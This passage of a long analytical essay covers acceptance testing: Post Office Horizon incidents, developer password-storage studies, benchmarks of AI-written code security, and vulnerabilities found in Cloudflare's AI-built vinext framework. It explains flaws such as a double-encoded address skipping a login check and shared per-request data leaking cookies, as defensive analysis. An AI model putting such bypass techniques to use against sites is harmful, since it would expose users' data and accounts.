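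Cipione could not tell from the documents he had read how the companies came to close the incident. After reading about it repeatedly, he found it closed with no comment on whether anyone had fixed the fault.

Post Office Limited partly answered this three weeks later, citing a letter of 20 March 2000 in which Keith Baines of the Post Office told Oppenheim that Pathway had met the four-week condition and had satisfactorily explained a "small number of apparent discrepancies". The letter shows which contractual condition ended the matter, but it does not include the explanations or show whether Pathway had removed the causes. Post Office Limited says it is unclear what either company did about such problems afterwards. It accepts that cash imbalances continued in 2000, but cannot say whether they had the same cause. Pathway staff kept one fault record open from May to September that year,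 and it ends with the hope that new code will make such incidents "very rare".

### Incident 298: lock-ups and frozen screens

The parties also had to invent a number for reliability. Criterion 536/1 required the counter's input devices and peripherals to be "reliable, robust and easy to use". In July 1999 the Post Office raised incident 298 after logging at least 25 lock-ups and frozen screens in four weeks. It said each one put a counter out of use for about 40 minutes.

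Pathway at first rated the incident low. It suggested that staff restarted counters as a "cure for all ills", or rested books on the keyboard, but accepted that there were "probably significant residual faults" it had not found. The September agreement allowed at most four reported incidents for every thirteen counter positions. In mid-November the Post Office expected Pathway to exceed this limit. Pathway later reported weekly figures below it, and by 12 January 2000 listed the incident as closed. Post Office Limited found nothing in the inquiry's evidence to show why it was closed.

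### Evidence for courts and records for subpostmasters

The acceptance criteria covered the use of Horizon's records as evidence. *Audit Acceptance Specification* (Dicks, 1998) required the audit trail, Horizon's permanent record of activity, to comply with requirement 829, which, according to a note, "specifies evidential admissibility". The security specification also refers to a Pathway procedure for producing, certifying and retaining "Evidential Information". The procedure's title includes the abbreviation PACE, presumably for the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, which then set conditions for using computer records in criminal trials in England and Wales.

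Both specifications predate the Codified Agreement, so the audit wording may have changed by the time of acceptance. But the concern remained in July 1999, when the Post Office raised incident 301. It reported that printer failures could damage a branch's accounting data, and listed "undermining of evidential quality of system outputs" among the effects. Pathway replied that it knew of no such failures and asked the Post Office to close the incident.

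The check on admissibility was a sample site visit to confirm that a satisfactory audit procedure was in operation. A visitor can see whether staff keep records and can retrieve them, but not whether the records are correct. Other audit criteria called for practical trials. The audit trail had to record who did what, when, where and why, and it had to be impossible to alter or delete. Horizon could have met all these criteria and still stored a wrong amount with the name of the person at the counter.

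The requirements and criteria provided much less for subpostmasters. The specification required Pathway to make the audit trail available for inspection by "the AUTHORITIES or their representatives", but did not mention subpostmasters. Neither the audit criteria for practical trial nor the criteria cited against incidents 298, 301 and 376 gave a subpostmaster the means to trace a shortfall. Criterion 820/8 came closest, requiring the counter software to "warn the User where there is the possibility that data are corrupt". A warning would have given a subpostmaster grounds to dispute a figure, but not the records needed to find out what had gone wrong. The counter software had its own acceptance specification, which may have come closer.

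The Post Office recognised that errors might harm subpostmasters. It had remarked on this on the form for incident 376, and in an August 1999 evaluation of the training incident it predicted that errors would "raise liability issues" between itself and subpostmasters. But the measures of success it listed for this problem were reductions in the number of errors, and none concerned how a subpostmaster could show that an error was not theirs.

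The Post Office later prosecuted more than 700 subpostmasters on the basis of Horizon data, according to Computer Weekly, and courts had overturned over 80 of the convictions by November 2022. The Court of Appeal (2024) says that every appellant in an earlier group of appeals argued that the reliability of Horizon data had been essential to the prosecution. These sources do not link any particular conviction to incident 376.

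### How far a better specification would have helped

The acceptance process found the integrity defect without a fuller specification. A permitted error rate in the original criteria might have shortened the argument over severity and made it harder for Pathway to propose a rate of 1.5 percent. But the parties amended the Codified Agreement three times in five months, and they could have negotiated a written limit away, as they did the rule that a high-severity fault blocked acceptance.

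The Post Office acted on the result. It refused acceptance in August, obtained a stricter error rate and an earlier date for the controls, and stopped the roll-out in November. Folkes told the inquiry that going cautiously to the next stage had not been unreasonable, although stability and integrity in full operation were still unproven. Pathway had refused the Post Office many design documents and had not told it about an internal report on the counter software, which blamed a lack of code reviews for "poor workmanship and bad code". Folkes said that the report would have tipped the balance towards abandoning the project. He and the other witnesses spoke with hindsight, but the Post Office's board minutes from September 1999 already recorded serious doubts about the software's reliability.

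The Post Office's decision to treat the matter as resolved is harder to defend. It had obtained a way to detect mismatches between the branches and its central systems, which protected its own accounts. But the fault that mattered most to a subpostmaster was a wrong figure in the branch, and the closing condition did not test for that. The parties wrote that condition themselves in September 1999 and could have included the subpostmaster's position in it, so in this respect acting on the result and completing the specification were the same problem.

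A suitable criterion would not have been difficult to write. It could have required, for example, that a subpostmaster be able to list every transaction behind a shortfall and obtain the system's log for the same period. The 299 branches in the live trial could have tested this with real accounts. Subpostmasters would then have had these records to show when the Post Office told them, as Computer Weekly reports, that they were the only ones having problems.

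However, the criterion would have bound only Pathway, and the Post Office made the decision to prosecute. The Post Office had written on an incident form in 1999 that a system failure could produce an error for which a subpostmaster might have to answer, but no acceptance test could make its investigators look at that form years later.

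## Asking and not asking for security: experiments on developers and AI models

The Post Office accepted Horizon only once, so nobody can know how things would have gone with a better-stated requirement. Researchers have been able to make that comparison for a much smaller job, storing passwords. They gave many programmers the same task, asked some of them for security without mentioning it to the rest, and compared the code. Others have since run similar experiments on AI models. The results help show whether a programmer or a model follows standard security advice unprompted and how much it helps to ask, which the studies of instruction files left open.

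### Why a login test accepts plain-text passwords

A login test registers a user, then checks that the right password lets the user in and a wrong one does not. A program that stores each password exactly as typed gives the same results as one that stores it safely, so the test can't distinguish them.

If somebody steals a database of plain-text passwords, they can use them at once, including on other sites where people have reused them. The usual protection is a hash function, which turns a password into a fixed-length string from which nobody can feasibly recover the password. At login, the program hashes what the user types and compares the result with the stored string.

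A thief can still hash one guess after another and look for a match, so good storage makes guessing slow. A salt is a random value that the program hashes together with each password, so a thief can't use tables of hashes computed in advance. Repeating the hash thousands of times slows down every guess. The methods bcrypt and PBKDF2 do both. MD5, an old hash function, is so fast that on its own it gives little protection.

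Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, turned this advice into a seven-point scale. A program earns one point each for hashing, salting, a long enough hash, enough repetitions, a random salt, a long enough salt, and a hash function that needs a lot of memory, which hinders attackers with specialised hardware. The researchers considered a program secure if it scored at least six, because six points matched good industry practice at the time.

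### The same task for students and freelancers

For the 2017 study, Naiakshina and colleagues recruited 20 computer science students at the University of Bonn and gave each a day to write the registration code for a social network. They told half the students that the study was about password storage and asked them to store passwords securely. They told the other half that it was about the usability of Java frameworks and did not mention security. Within each half, five students worked with Spring, which includes a ready-made password encoder, and five with JSF, where they had to write or find the protection themselves.

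None of the ten students who were told nothing about security protected the passwords at all. Of the ten who were asked for security, seven hashed the passwords and four scored six points.

Lack of knowledge explains little of this. The five students who had Spring and were not asked for security all understood hashing well when the researchers interviewed them, and the encoder was available to them. One student who was asked for security could not explain hashing correctly but used the encoder and scored six, although the program as a whole did not work. In a pilot, some students went back and added secure storage after just reading the questions about it in the exit survey.

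*Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, 2018) extended the sample to 40 students, 18 of them from the earlier study. Only two of the 20 students who were not asked for security tried to store passwords securely, and both gave up. Fourteen of the 20 who were asked tried, and 12 achieved some protection.

Students in a laboratory know that no real passwords are at risk, and 15 of the 28 students who left passwords unprotected said they would have done better for a real employer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, therefore posed as a start-up with a site for sharing sports photos and hired freelancers to write its registration code. The 43 freelancers whose work they analysed averaged eight years of programming experience, and nearly all of them believed the job was real. Danilova,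 Naiakshina and colleagues (2020), in *Replication*, repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were taking part in research.

| Participants | What counted as secure | Not asked for security | Asked for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, 2017 | at least 6 of 7 points | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Students, 2018 | some protection | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Freelancers, 2019 | any hashing, in the first version delivered | 4 of 21 | 13 of 21 |
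| Freelancers, 2020 | the researchers' label "secure" | 5 of 21 | 15 of 22 |

The 2019 row leaves out one freelancer who suspected that the job was a study. The two rows for freelancers are so similar that pretending to be a real client seems to have made little difference. In every row, asking for security helped a great deal, but many of those who were asked still failed, from about a third of the freelancers in 2020 to six of the ten students in 2017.

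The results also depend on the definition of "secure". Of the 13 freelancers who met the 2019 definition after being asked, five had used MD5 without a salt, which earns one point out of seven. Only five scored six. Most developers did something when asked for secure storage, but the request did not specify how much security was enough, and many relied on methods they had learned years earlier.

In the 2019 study, eighteen freelancers first delivered code that stored passwords in plain text, and the supposed client then asked each of them to store the passwords securely. Twelve responded with hashing. Three used encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse. The other three used Base64, which only rewrites data in a different set of characters and which anyone can reverse without a key.

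The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything that looked hashed, because a client who knew nothing about security would do the same. In the end, eight of the 43 freelancers delivered Base64, and all eight passed. The test was weak because it could not distinguish a protected password from one that only looked hashed.

### Whose job security was

Several participants thought somebody else was responsible for security. One student expected a company to have "another person that understood these kinds of things". Another said that a security company would have been different, "because they would have minded".

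Ten of the freelancers said that the client should ask for security in the task description, and some of them had received a description that did. One freelancer whose description did not asked the client where the requirement for password encryption was written, and wanted another €20 to add it. Another called the addition "a piece of cake" and delivered unsalted MD5 ten minutes later.

The freelancers' position is defensible as a reading of a contract. But clients often rely on a developer's expertise because they don't know what to ask for. If the developer then relies on the client's wording, nobody decides how to store the passwords.

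Thirty freelancers said that they store passwords securely even without instructions, but 14 of them had first delivered an insecure version, so interviews alone would have overstated how secure their work was. Freelancers also accepted the job less often when the offer asked for secure storage. At €100, 12 of 18 accepted when the offer left security out, but only 11 of 31 when it asked for secure storage. At €200, the figures were 11 of 14 and 14 of 20. The numbers are small, but they suggest that freelancers saw security as extra work. Clients who state the requirement may therefore have to pay more or wait longer for someone to take the job.

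Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021), in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, tested whether developers think of security themselves if they first write down what they are going to build. They recruited 138 developers online and asked about half to write a specification for password storage before writing the code, without mentioning security to either group. The mean score on the seven-point scale was 1.03 with the specification and 0.47 without it. More than half of those who wrote a specification on request still scored zero. Two developers reached six points, both in the specification group, so the exercise may help a few people who already know what to do, but it can't make up for a requirement that neither the client nor the developer thinks of.

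### How BaxBench and DualGauge score a program

Researchers first tested only whether programs written by AI models worked, and later added separate security tests. Two benchmarks now run both kinds of test on the same program and report a joint pass if it passes every test.

In BaxBench, a benchmark that Vero and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model writes the back end of a web application, the part that runs on a server. Farinha (2026) describes its scoring in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*. The benchmark has 392 tasks, made up of 28 scenarios in each of 14 combinations of programming language and framework. The model receives a formal description of the requests that the program must answer. The benchmark starts the finished program, runs functional tests and then launches real attacks on it. A program earns a joint pass if it passes the functional tests and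 no attack succeeds.

*DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses shorter tasks and a different way of judging the programs. It pairs each of 307 task descriptions, written in ordinary language without any code, with functional and security tests. Each security test specifies an attack and an outcome the attack must not achieve, so any defence that prevents that outcome counts. A program scores a joint pass only if it passes every test of both kinds.

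Patir and colleagues give an example of why a program's output is not enough to judge its security. Two programs receive a file path that an attacker chose to reach a forbidden file. Both return nothing and exit normally, but one rejects the path, while the other tries to open the file and happens to fail. Telling them apart requires a record of what they did, just as finding a plain-text password requires looking in the database. DualGauge therefore gives a language model the code, the attack and a trace of the run, and asks it whether the code defended against the attack.

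### Results when nobody mentions security

BaxBench has three versions of its prompt. One leaves security out, one tells the model to follow security best practices, and one lists the weaknesses the tests look for. The table gives the results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, which Farinha read from the benchmark's leaderboard on 4 October 2026. The last column is joint passes divided by functional passes.

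| Prompt | Functional pass | Joint pass | Joint as a share of functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security left out | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| "Follow security best practices" | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Tested weaknesses listed | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

When neither was asked for security, the model did far better than the students. About two thirds of its working programs withstood every attack in the benchmark. A general reminder about security improved the result by ten percentage points. Listing every tested weakness improved it by only 12.5 points and reduced functional correctness more than the reminder did. So for this model, on these tests, most of the benefit of asking came from mentioning security at all.

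The results on DualGauge are much lower. Of the ten models that Patir and colleagues ran in all three of the benchmark's languages, OpenAI's GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting did best. In Python it passed the whole functional suite on 38.6 percent of tasks, the whole security suite on 34.5 percent, and both on 14.8 percent. It did worse in C++ and JavaScript. One coding agent, OpenAI's Codex running on GPT-5.4, did better, passing both suites on 24.3 percent of Python tasks. OpenHands, another agent running on the same model, passed both on 9.5 percent.

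These rates depend heavily on the all-or-nothing scoring, since GPT-5 passed 73 percent of the individual tests of each kind in Python. About 38 percent of the GPT-5 programs that passed every functional test also passed every security test, compared with about 35 percent of all its programs. For Codex, the figures were 52 and 51 percent. So on these tasks, passing the functional tests gave someone deciding whether to accept a program almost no extra reason to believe it was secure.

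Checkmarx and Veracode, which sell security tools and gain if customers worry about AI-written code, have published similar findings. In a 2026 test of four models, funded by Checkmarx, 83 to 95 percent of results passed the functional tests, but only 24 to 36 percent passed both the functional and security tests. Veracode reported in October 2026 that the pass rate in its own tests had risen from 56 to 62 percent. Those tests check only security, so a program can pass them without working as intended, and the rate isn't comparable with Checkmarx's joint figure.

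### Defences that are present but incomplete

Patir and colleagues read 60 failed cases, 30 from models and 30 from coding agents, to see what had gone wrong. Ten of the programs failed to control their input, and nine of those contained a guard, such as a length limit or a list of forbidden strings, that did not stop the attack. In the surname search from the first section, such a guard might refuse any input that contains the database command `DROP` but still accept `x' OR '1'='1`. The presence of these guards suggests that models don't write insecure code simply because nobody asked for security, as one would then expect the failed programs to contain no defences.

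This counts against the simplest version of the "nobody asked" explanation. The models added a defence without being asked, so they were more like the freelancers who used unsalted MD5 than the students who stored passwords in plain text. Patir and colleagues conclude that models have learned the secure patterns but apply them incompletely. However, there are only ten cases, and all of them are failures, so they do not show how often an unrequested defence is complete.

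In DualGauge, coding agents could run and revise their programs, but the only tests they had were ones they wrote themselves. If an agent's tests did not include the attack that defeated its guard, the guard passed and the agent had no reason to improve it. Most revisions dealt with obstacles to running the program, such as a missing package or a server that would not start. DualGauge limits this finding to tasks that start from an empty folder, since agents usually work in projects that already have code and tests.

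A more complex version of the explanation is still possible. The prompts contained no request for security, but they also contained no description of a sufficient defence. More detailed requirements might turn a partial guard into a complete one, and Farinha set out to test something close to this.

### Delivering requirements before the code is written

Farinha had written a security manual and turned it into a database of requirements, such as general validation of external input. The requirements are "governed", meaning that each has a fixed identifier, a source in the manual and a level of risk at which it applies. A program without access to the tests selects the requirements that match the text of a task, and the coding agent or model receives them before it starts writing. The requirements contain no code and no solution to the task.

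The study compared this with the ordinary prompts of both benchmarks. On DualGauge, the agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, wrote programs for 59 Python tasks with and without the requirements. On BaxBench, Farinha used all 28 scenarios and added a condition whose prompt listed the tested weaknesses. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each program in a single reply. In the other two, Claude Code wrote the programs, using the Python framework FastAPI in one run and Flask in the other. Each condition had one program per task.

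| Run | Ordinary prompt: functional / joint | Requirements delivered: functional / joint | Tested weaknesses listed: functional / joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DualGauge, 59 tasks | 25 / 12 | 20 / 18 | not run |
| BaxBench, single reply, 28 tasks | 26 / 17 | 21 / 18 | 27 / 23 |
| BaxBench, agent with FastAPI, 28 tasks | 23 / 16 | 18 / 15 | 22 / 20 |
| BaxBench, agent with Flask, 28 tasks | 24 / 18 | 19 / 16 | 18 / 15 |

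The clearest gain was in security on DualGauge. With the requirements, 46 of 59 programs (78.0 percent) passed every security test, compared with 26 (44.1 percent) without them. A difference that large would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The share of individual security tests passed also rose, from 77.4 to 93.0 percent. The improvement was concentrated in about half the tasks. For example, programs written with the requirements passed all nine tests for false entries that an attacker plants in a log, while those written without them passed none.

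Joint passes, which Farinha had chosen in advance as the main measure, rose from 12 to 18. This could be chance (p = 0.109). Functional passes fell from 25 to 20.

On BaxBench, the study emphasises that the share of functionally correct programs that no attack defeated rose from 65 to 86 percent in the single-reply run. The counts were 17 of 26 programs without the requirements and 18 of 21 with them. Most of the rise comes from the drop of five in the number of working programs, since only one more program both worked and withstood every attack. In the two agent runs, the number of programs that did both fell slightly.

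The results favour the requirements somewhat more if the comparison ignores whether the programs work. In the single-reply run, the benchmark could complete its security tests on 17 programs both with and without the requirements. Four of these were vulnerable only without the requirements, and none were vulnerable only with them. This difference is in the expected direction, but four cases are too few to rule out chance.

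The results call for caution because Farinha tested a knowledge base and a selection program he had made himself, and no outside experts had reviewed the requirements. He finalized the knowledge base before the tests, but he had revised the agent's instructions during trial runs that included 33 of the 59 DualGauge tasks. A fault in the benchmark also kept 22 of the programs written with the requirements from starting. Before Farinha repaired it, programs written with the requirements had 11 joint passes, against 12 for the ordinary prompt. The repair changed the security result only from 44 programs to 46.

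The absolute pass rates also seem to depend on the set-up. Without the requirements, Claude Code achieved joint passes on 20.3 percent of tasks in this study, while Patir and colleagues had measured 4.9 percent for the same agent and model in Python. The two studies used different task samples, judges and instructions about answer format, so only comparisons within each study are reliable.

A more basic limit is that Farinha left out BaxBench's general reminder to follow best practices. The published results show that this reminder alone brings most of the gain that the list of weaknesses does. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the detailed requirements from the effect of mentioning security at all. A team would need that comparison to decide whether to maintain a database of requirements or add a line to an instruction file.

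### Why a list of the tested weaknesses flatters the result

In Farinha's single-reply run, the prompt that lists the tested weaknesses raised joint passes from 17 to 23 of 28, a gain of 21 percentage points. This does not show that a developer can get the same gain by just asking for security.

Each BaxBench scenario has between one and four security tests, and the prompt's list of weaknesses comes from those tests. The benchmark therefore measures improvement only on weaknesses the prompt has told the model to avoid. Suppose a program would have ten holes and the benchmark checks for two of them. A prompt that names those two can change the verdict from insecure to secure while the other eight remain. A developer writing such a list for a real program would have to know beforehand which attacks the program will face. BaxBench calls the prompt unrealistic and uses it only to estimate the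 most that prompting could achieve.

One scenario shows the advantage directly. Its tests include a malicious regular expression, a search pattern that takes the program an enormous time to evaluate. Farinha's selection program selected 41 requirements for this scenario, but none covered how long a pattern takes to evaluate. The model failed the test when given the requirements and when given the ordinary prompt, but passed it when the prompt named the weakness.

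The score can also miss the opposite difference. In the single-reply run, working programs written with the requirements and with the list were about equally likely to withstand the attacks (86 and 85 percent). But Farinha found limits on request rates or resource use in 16 of the 28 programs written with the requirements and in none of the others. Limits on the length of input fields appeared in 25 programs written with the requirements, nine written with the list and none written with the ordinary prompt. The search showed only that these controls were present, not that they worked. The benchmark gives no credit for them because it has no tests for them.

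### Security tests that miss weaknesses or reject safe code

All the results for AI models depend on security tests, which can be as incomplete as any other acceptance tests. BaxBench checks for 13 types of weakness in total, so a program that withstands its attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

Some passes are wrong. In two of Farinha's DualGauge tasks, the program did not run under the tests, but the judge read the code and passed it on every security test. Another task asked for a password hash with a fixed salt. The program passed all its security tests, even though a fixed salt is predictable, which defeats much of its purpose. The developer could not both follow the written requirement and store passwords well.

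Language models also make mistakes as judges. Patir and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 307 cases and found good agreement, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) of about 0.9. Agreement was weaker on SQL injection, the attack in the duplicate-finder example, but they had only a few such cases. Two stronger models were no better overall as judges. When the researchers simulated the judges' errors, the ranking of the tested models hardly changed.

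The functional tests can reject safe code. Six BaxBench programs that worked with the ordinary prompt failed in the single-reply run with Farinha's requirements. Two had real faults, and the other four were stricter than the tests allowed. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test registered a user with the password "pass1". Another would not start because the benchmark gave it a secret key of only 11 characters.

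The description of the login scenario lists two fields for a login request, an email address and a password, but the functional test also sends the user's name. The model followed an instruction to reject unknown fields, so the test reported that a valid login had failed. One of the security tests used the same request, so the benchmark could not assess the program's security either.

Missing security tests make joint pass rates too high, while overstrict functional tests make them too low. A figure such as 14.8 percent is therefore not an estimate of how many programs are fit for use. When the same tests judge code written with and without a request for security, missing tests may affect both conditions similarly, but overstrict tests more often fail code written to stricter requirements. This biases the comparison against asking for security.

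Farinha tried to measure this bias by rerunning the agents' BaxBench programs with longer passwords, a longer secret key and valid card numbers. With FastAPI, the prompt with the requirements now produced 20 joint passes and the ordinary prompt 17. With Flask, both produced 19. The prompt that lists the tested weaknesses produced 21 with FastAPI and 18 with Flask. Overstrict tests seem to explain much of the functional loss, but correcting them did not produce a clear joint gain, and Farinha chose the corrections after seeing the results.

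The test isn't at fault for every rejection. A firm may have an old mobile app that sends the extra field, or thousands of customers with short passwords. A program that turns them away fails those customers, even if it follows good security advice. The benchmark's tasks mention neither security nor the needs of existing customers, so they don't settle which should take priority.

Farinha proposes to score programs on the share of applicable requirements they meet, with a trace from each requirement to the code. Most of the programs in the single-reply run already cited requirement numbers in their comments, and the required control was usually present in the same file. But a comment takes little effort to write, and in two of the 371 DualGauge security verdicts on programs written with the requirements, the judge's stated reason for a pass was a requirement number in a code comment. Farinha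 plans instead to evaluate programs with automatic checking tools and experts who do not know how each program was produced.

Even with a good evaluator of this kind, someone still has to decide which requirements apply, and a general manual can't include a firm's own rules, such as one that limits a clerk to one branch's records.

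## Cloudflare's vinext: a test suite used as the specification

Farinha had to write a security manual before a program could select requirements from it. Some programmers would skip such a document and use tests to specify what the software must do. Cloudflare, which hosts websites and protects them from attack, came close to trying this in February 2026, when one of its engineers had an AI model rebuild a popular web framework with the framework's own tests as a guide. The rebuilt framework passed its tests, but within days outside researchers found ways for a visitor to see another visitor's data or get past a login check.

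### Can tests replace a specification?

Martin and Melnik (2008), in *Tests and Requirements, Requirements and Tests*, argue that concrete requirements and acceptance tests blend into each other, like the two sides of a paper strip joined into a Möbius loop. A team can specify what a system should do by writing tests, then verify the system by running them. They use FIT, a tool whose tests are tables that people can read as requirements without knowing its syntax. In a Microsoft blog post of the same title about the article, Melnik states the claim as an "equivalence hypothesis", which holds that tests and requirements get harder to tell apart as they become more formal, and at the limit are equivalent.

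Martin (2013), in *Test First*, went further, arguing that a test suite is the specification if a team trusts it enough to ship the software whenever it passes. Such a suite is a goal of test-driven development, the practice of writing each test before the code that has to pass it, and Martin argues that it must describe everything the system does. If a team lost all its code but kept its tests, he says, it could write the system again by making the tests pass one at a time, and the new version would be better designed. He considers losing the tests worse, because the code would decay once nobody dared to clean it up.

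The computer scientist Bertrand Meyer takes the opposite view in his August 2008 article *Seven Principles of Software Testing*, where he writes that "tests are no substitute for specifications." Each test is a single instance, and even a million instances lack the generality of a specification. He blames several software disasters on the belief that a test suite can serve as a specification. In those cases, nobody had thought of some extreme case. He concedes that specifications can miss cases too, but says that writing one at least requires an effort to generalise. A program can also generate tests from a specification, but a human has to derive a specification from tests.

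In a later article, CACM's *A Fundamental Duality of Software Engineering*, Meyer asks readers to guess a function from its values. For the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 it gives 0, 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Most people would say that it squares its input, which gives 36 for 6 and 1,000,000 for 1,000. But another formula matches all six values:

−10 + 5x + |2x − 3| + |2x − 7|

(The bars mean absolute value.) This gives 34 for 6 and 8,980 for 1,000. Meyer calls the values hints. Adding more of them rules out more candidates but never leaves only one. He also describes an early assignment to evaluate a contractor's system. The program handled all 15 test cases listed in the contract perfectly but "did little else", and his company had to pay.

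The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Martin says what a team could do with a suite that describes everything, and Meyer doubts that a suite can. In practice, readers can often infer the rule that the tests leave unstated. Someone who finds Meyer's six values in a table of tests will assume that the author meant squares, and will usually be right, because people choose tests to illustrate a rule. A suite can therefore serve as a specification wherever its readers would guess the rule its authors intended. The programming newsletter Computer Things takes a middle position. It accepts a single test, that the largest of 1, 3 and 2 is 3, as a specification because one can ask whether a program satisfies it. But a program that always returned the second item in a list would also satisfy that test.

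Neither side offers much help with non-functional requirements. Meyer himself lists performance and usability among the things specifications typically leave out, so a team still has to test them after proving that the program meets its specification.

### How Cloudflare built vinext

Developers build websites on a framework to avoid writing the common parts themselves. Next.js, a framework developed by Vercel, matches web addresses to pages, assembles pages on a server and stores results for reuse, among other things. Vercel also sells hosting, and Cloudflare complains that Next.js sites are hard to run on other companies' platforms. On 24 February 2026, Cloudflare's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* introduced vinext, which offers developers the same functions and settings as Next.js but runs on different code. Steve Faulkner, the engineering manager who wrote the article, directed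 the work, and Anthropic's model Claude wrote almost all the code.

Faulkner spent a couple of hours planning the architecture with Claude. He then repeatedly defined a task, and Claude wrote the code and tests for it. The test suite served as the acceptance test for each change. If the suite passed, the change went into the project. If it failed, Claude received the error messages and tried again. The work took less than a week, more than 800 sessions and about $1,100 in model fees.

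The suite had over 1,700 unit tests, which check pieces of the code, and 380 tests that operate a browser. Some came directly from the Next.js project, and Faulkner says they provided "a specification we could verify against mechanically". Much of the appeal is that an agent can run a suite hundreds of times without asking anybody, which it can't do with a written requirement such as "No visitor may see another visitor's data".

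Faulkner says that even with the tests, he regularly had to redirect the model, and some of its changes looked right but did not match what Next.js does. Other AI agents reviewed the changes. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* quotes a developer who inferred from the one-week schedule that no human had gone through the code, and Faulkner's account gives little reason to doubt it.

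Cloudflare did measure some non-functional qualities. After every merge, it timed how long vinext took to build a sample site. The announcement lists 1.67 seconds for the fastest version, compared with 7.38 for Next.js. Vinext also sent 57 percent less code to the browser than Next.js. Faulkner notes that these figures do not measure how fast a live site responds, and he describes no comparable routine check for security.

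The announcement also says that vinext covered 94 percent of the Next.js interface, meaning the functions and settings that developers use. That figure measures how much of the interface was present, but gives little information about how each part behaves under attack or heavy use. Faulkner warned that vinext was experimental and that nobody had tried it with "any meaningful traffic at scale". But the same article called it a drop-in replacement for Next.js and reported that a US government beta site, CIO.gov, was already running it in production.

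This comes close to Martin's thought experiment, with two differences. Cloudflare had only part of the original suite, which made the job harder, but the original code still existed. Claude had learned a great deal about Next.js in training, and Faulkner saw it look inside Next.js to work out a bug. Where the tests left a gap, the model could often guess the intended rule, much as Meyer's readers guess squares.

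### Audits by companies with something to sell

Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, posted as rauchg that Vercel had found seven vulnerabilities in vinext and reported them to Cloudflare: two critical, two high, two medium and one low. He called vinext "vibe-coded", slang for software made by prompting an AI without reading the code closely. Vercel competes with Cloudflare, which had just copied the interface of Vercel's main product, so Vercel had a strong incentive to look for flaws. The post does not describe the individual vulnerabilities.

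*Vibe-Hacking Cloudflare's vinext*, by Pedhapati and Jaiswal, gives much more detail. They run research at Hacktron, which sells AI security scanning. Its scanner examined vinext overnight and returned 45 findings. Pedhapati removed some minor issues and a few false positives, and kept 24 findings that he had validated by hand. Four are rated critical, seven high, eight medium and five lower. He cautions that the scanner often misjudges severity but stands by the critical ratings. Hacktron's total can't be added to Vercel's, because Vercel had independently reported a few of the same bugs. Several of the 24 also share a cause.

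Hacktron's commercial interest is more reason to doubt its general conclusions than its evidence for particular defects. Pedhapati and Jaiswal published the faulty code and the results of attacks on demonstration sites, so others could check them. But their claim that securing AI-built software requires spending at least as much on AI-driven attacks as was spent on building it is close to a sales pitch.

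They say first versions written by humans are "just as fragile" and are almost always the easy target in their audits. They think AI makes the problem worse because code now appears faster than anyone can examine it. There is no way to tell from vinext whether a human team would have done better. By Faulkner's account, several companies had tried to rebuild Next.js and none had succeeded, so there is no human version to audit.

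### One visitor's data in another visitor's page

A web server usually works on several requests at once, starting on the next while one waits for a database. The framework therefore has to keep each request's data separate, including the session cookie, a piece of text that the browser sends with every request to show who has logged in.

The standard tool for this can give every request a separate store. In vinext, Claude used a different function of that tool, which attaches data to whatever the server is running at the time. That function is unavailable on Cloudflare Workers, the hosting service Cloudflare mainly built vinext for. When there was no store, the code used a single object that all requests shared.

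Suppose Alice's request is waiting for the database when Bob's arrives. Bob's data overwrites Alice's in the shared object. When the server returns to Alice's request, it reads Bob's cookie and may send her Bob's page. According to Pedhapati and Jaiswal, every site running vinext on Workers used the shared object for every request by default. All four critical findings concern data that requests share in this way.

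They write that the model chose the function because it was simpler and all the tests passed. They can't know why the model chose it, but they explain why the tests passed. The tests sent only one request at a time, and a shared object works correctly when requests don't overlap.

This is a weak test. The suite could check that a page received its visitor's cookie, but only when the fault could not appear, just as a file of ten customers could not show that the duplicate finder was slow. A test that could catch the fault would send overlapping requests from two users with different cookies and check that neither response contained the other user's data. It would have to hold the first request open until the second arrived, or it might pass by luck. It would also have to run on Workers, where the code always used the shared object.

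### A cache that ignored who had logged in

A cache stores the answer to a request under a key, a label made from details of the request, so that the server can find and reuse the answer later. In vinext the key contained the request's address, its type and any data in its body. It left out the headers, which are extra information sent with a request and often show who is logged in.

A site might fetch each customer's profile from the same internal address and cache the response for 60 seconds. If Alice's request comes first, the server stores her profile. Bob's request has a different login but the same cache key, so he gets Alice's profile, and so does a visitor who hasn't logged in.

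The same site would be safe on Next.js. Pedhapati and Jaiswal say that when a request has login headers, Next.js keeps the response out of the shared cache. They say this rule developed out of incidents on live sites and appears in neither the documentation nor the test cases. They do not name any of these incidents or explain how they established that the rule was undocumented.

If they are right, the gap is a need that nobody stated. A human or AI rebuilding the cache from the documentation and tests would probably have left the rule out. In a sense, vinext did exactly what the site's developer asked by keeping the answer for 60 seconds. If the rule does appear in some document, the gap is instead a requirement that was stated but not tested.

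The missing test is short, and writing it is easier than knowing that the case needs one. Two users with different logins fetch the same address one after the other, then someone without a login does, and the test fails if any of them receives another's data. The requests do not have to overlap.

### An access check that read a different address

Site owners often put login checks in middleware, which is code that the framework runs before it serves a page. For example, the middleware might send anyone without a session cookie to the login page if the address begins with `/admin`. After the middleware runs, the framework's router works out which page the address refers to.

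A web address can encode a character as a percent sign followed by two digits or letters. The percent sign can be encoded too, so someone can encode an address twice, and the server must decode it twice to recover the plain version. Vinext decoded addresses once before the middleware and again before the router. If an attacker sent a twice-encoded address for the admin page, the middleware received a half-decoded version that did not begin with `/admin`, so it skipped the login check. The second decoding recovered the plain address, and the router served the page.

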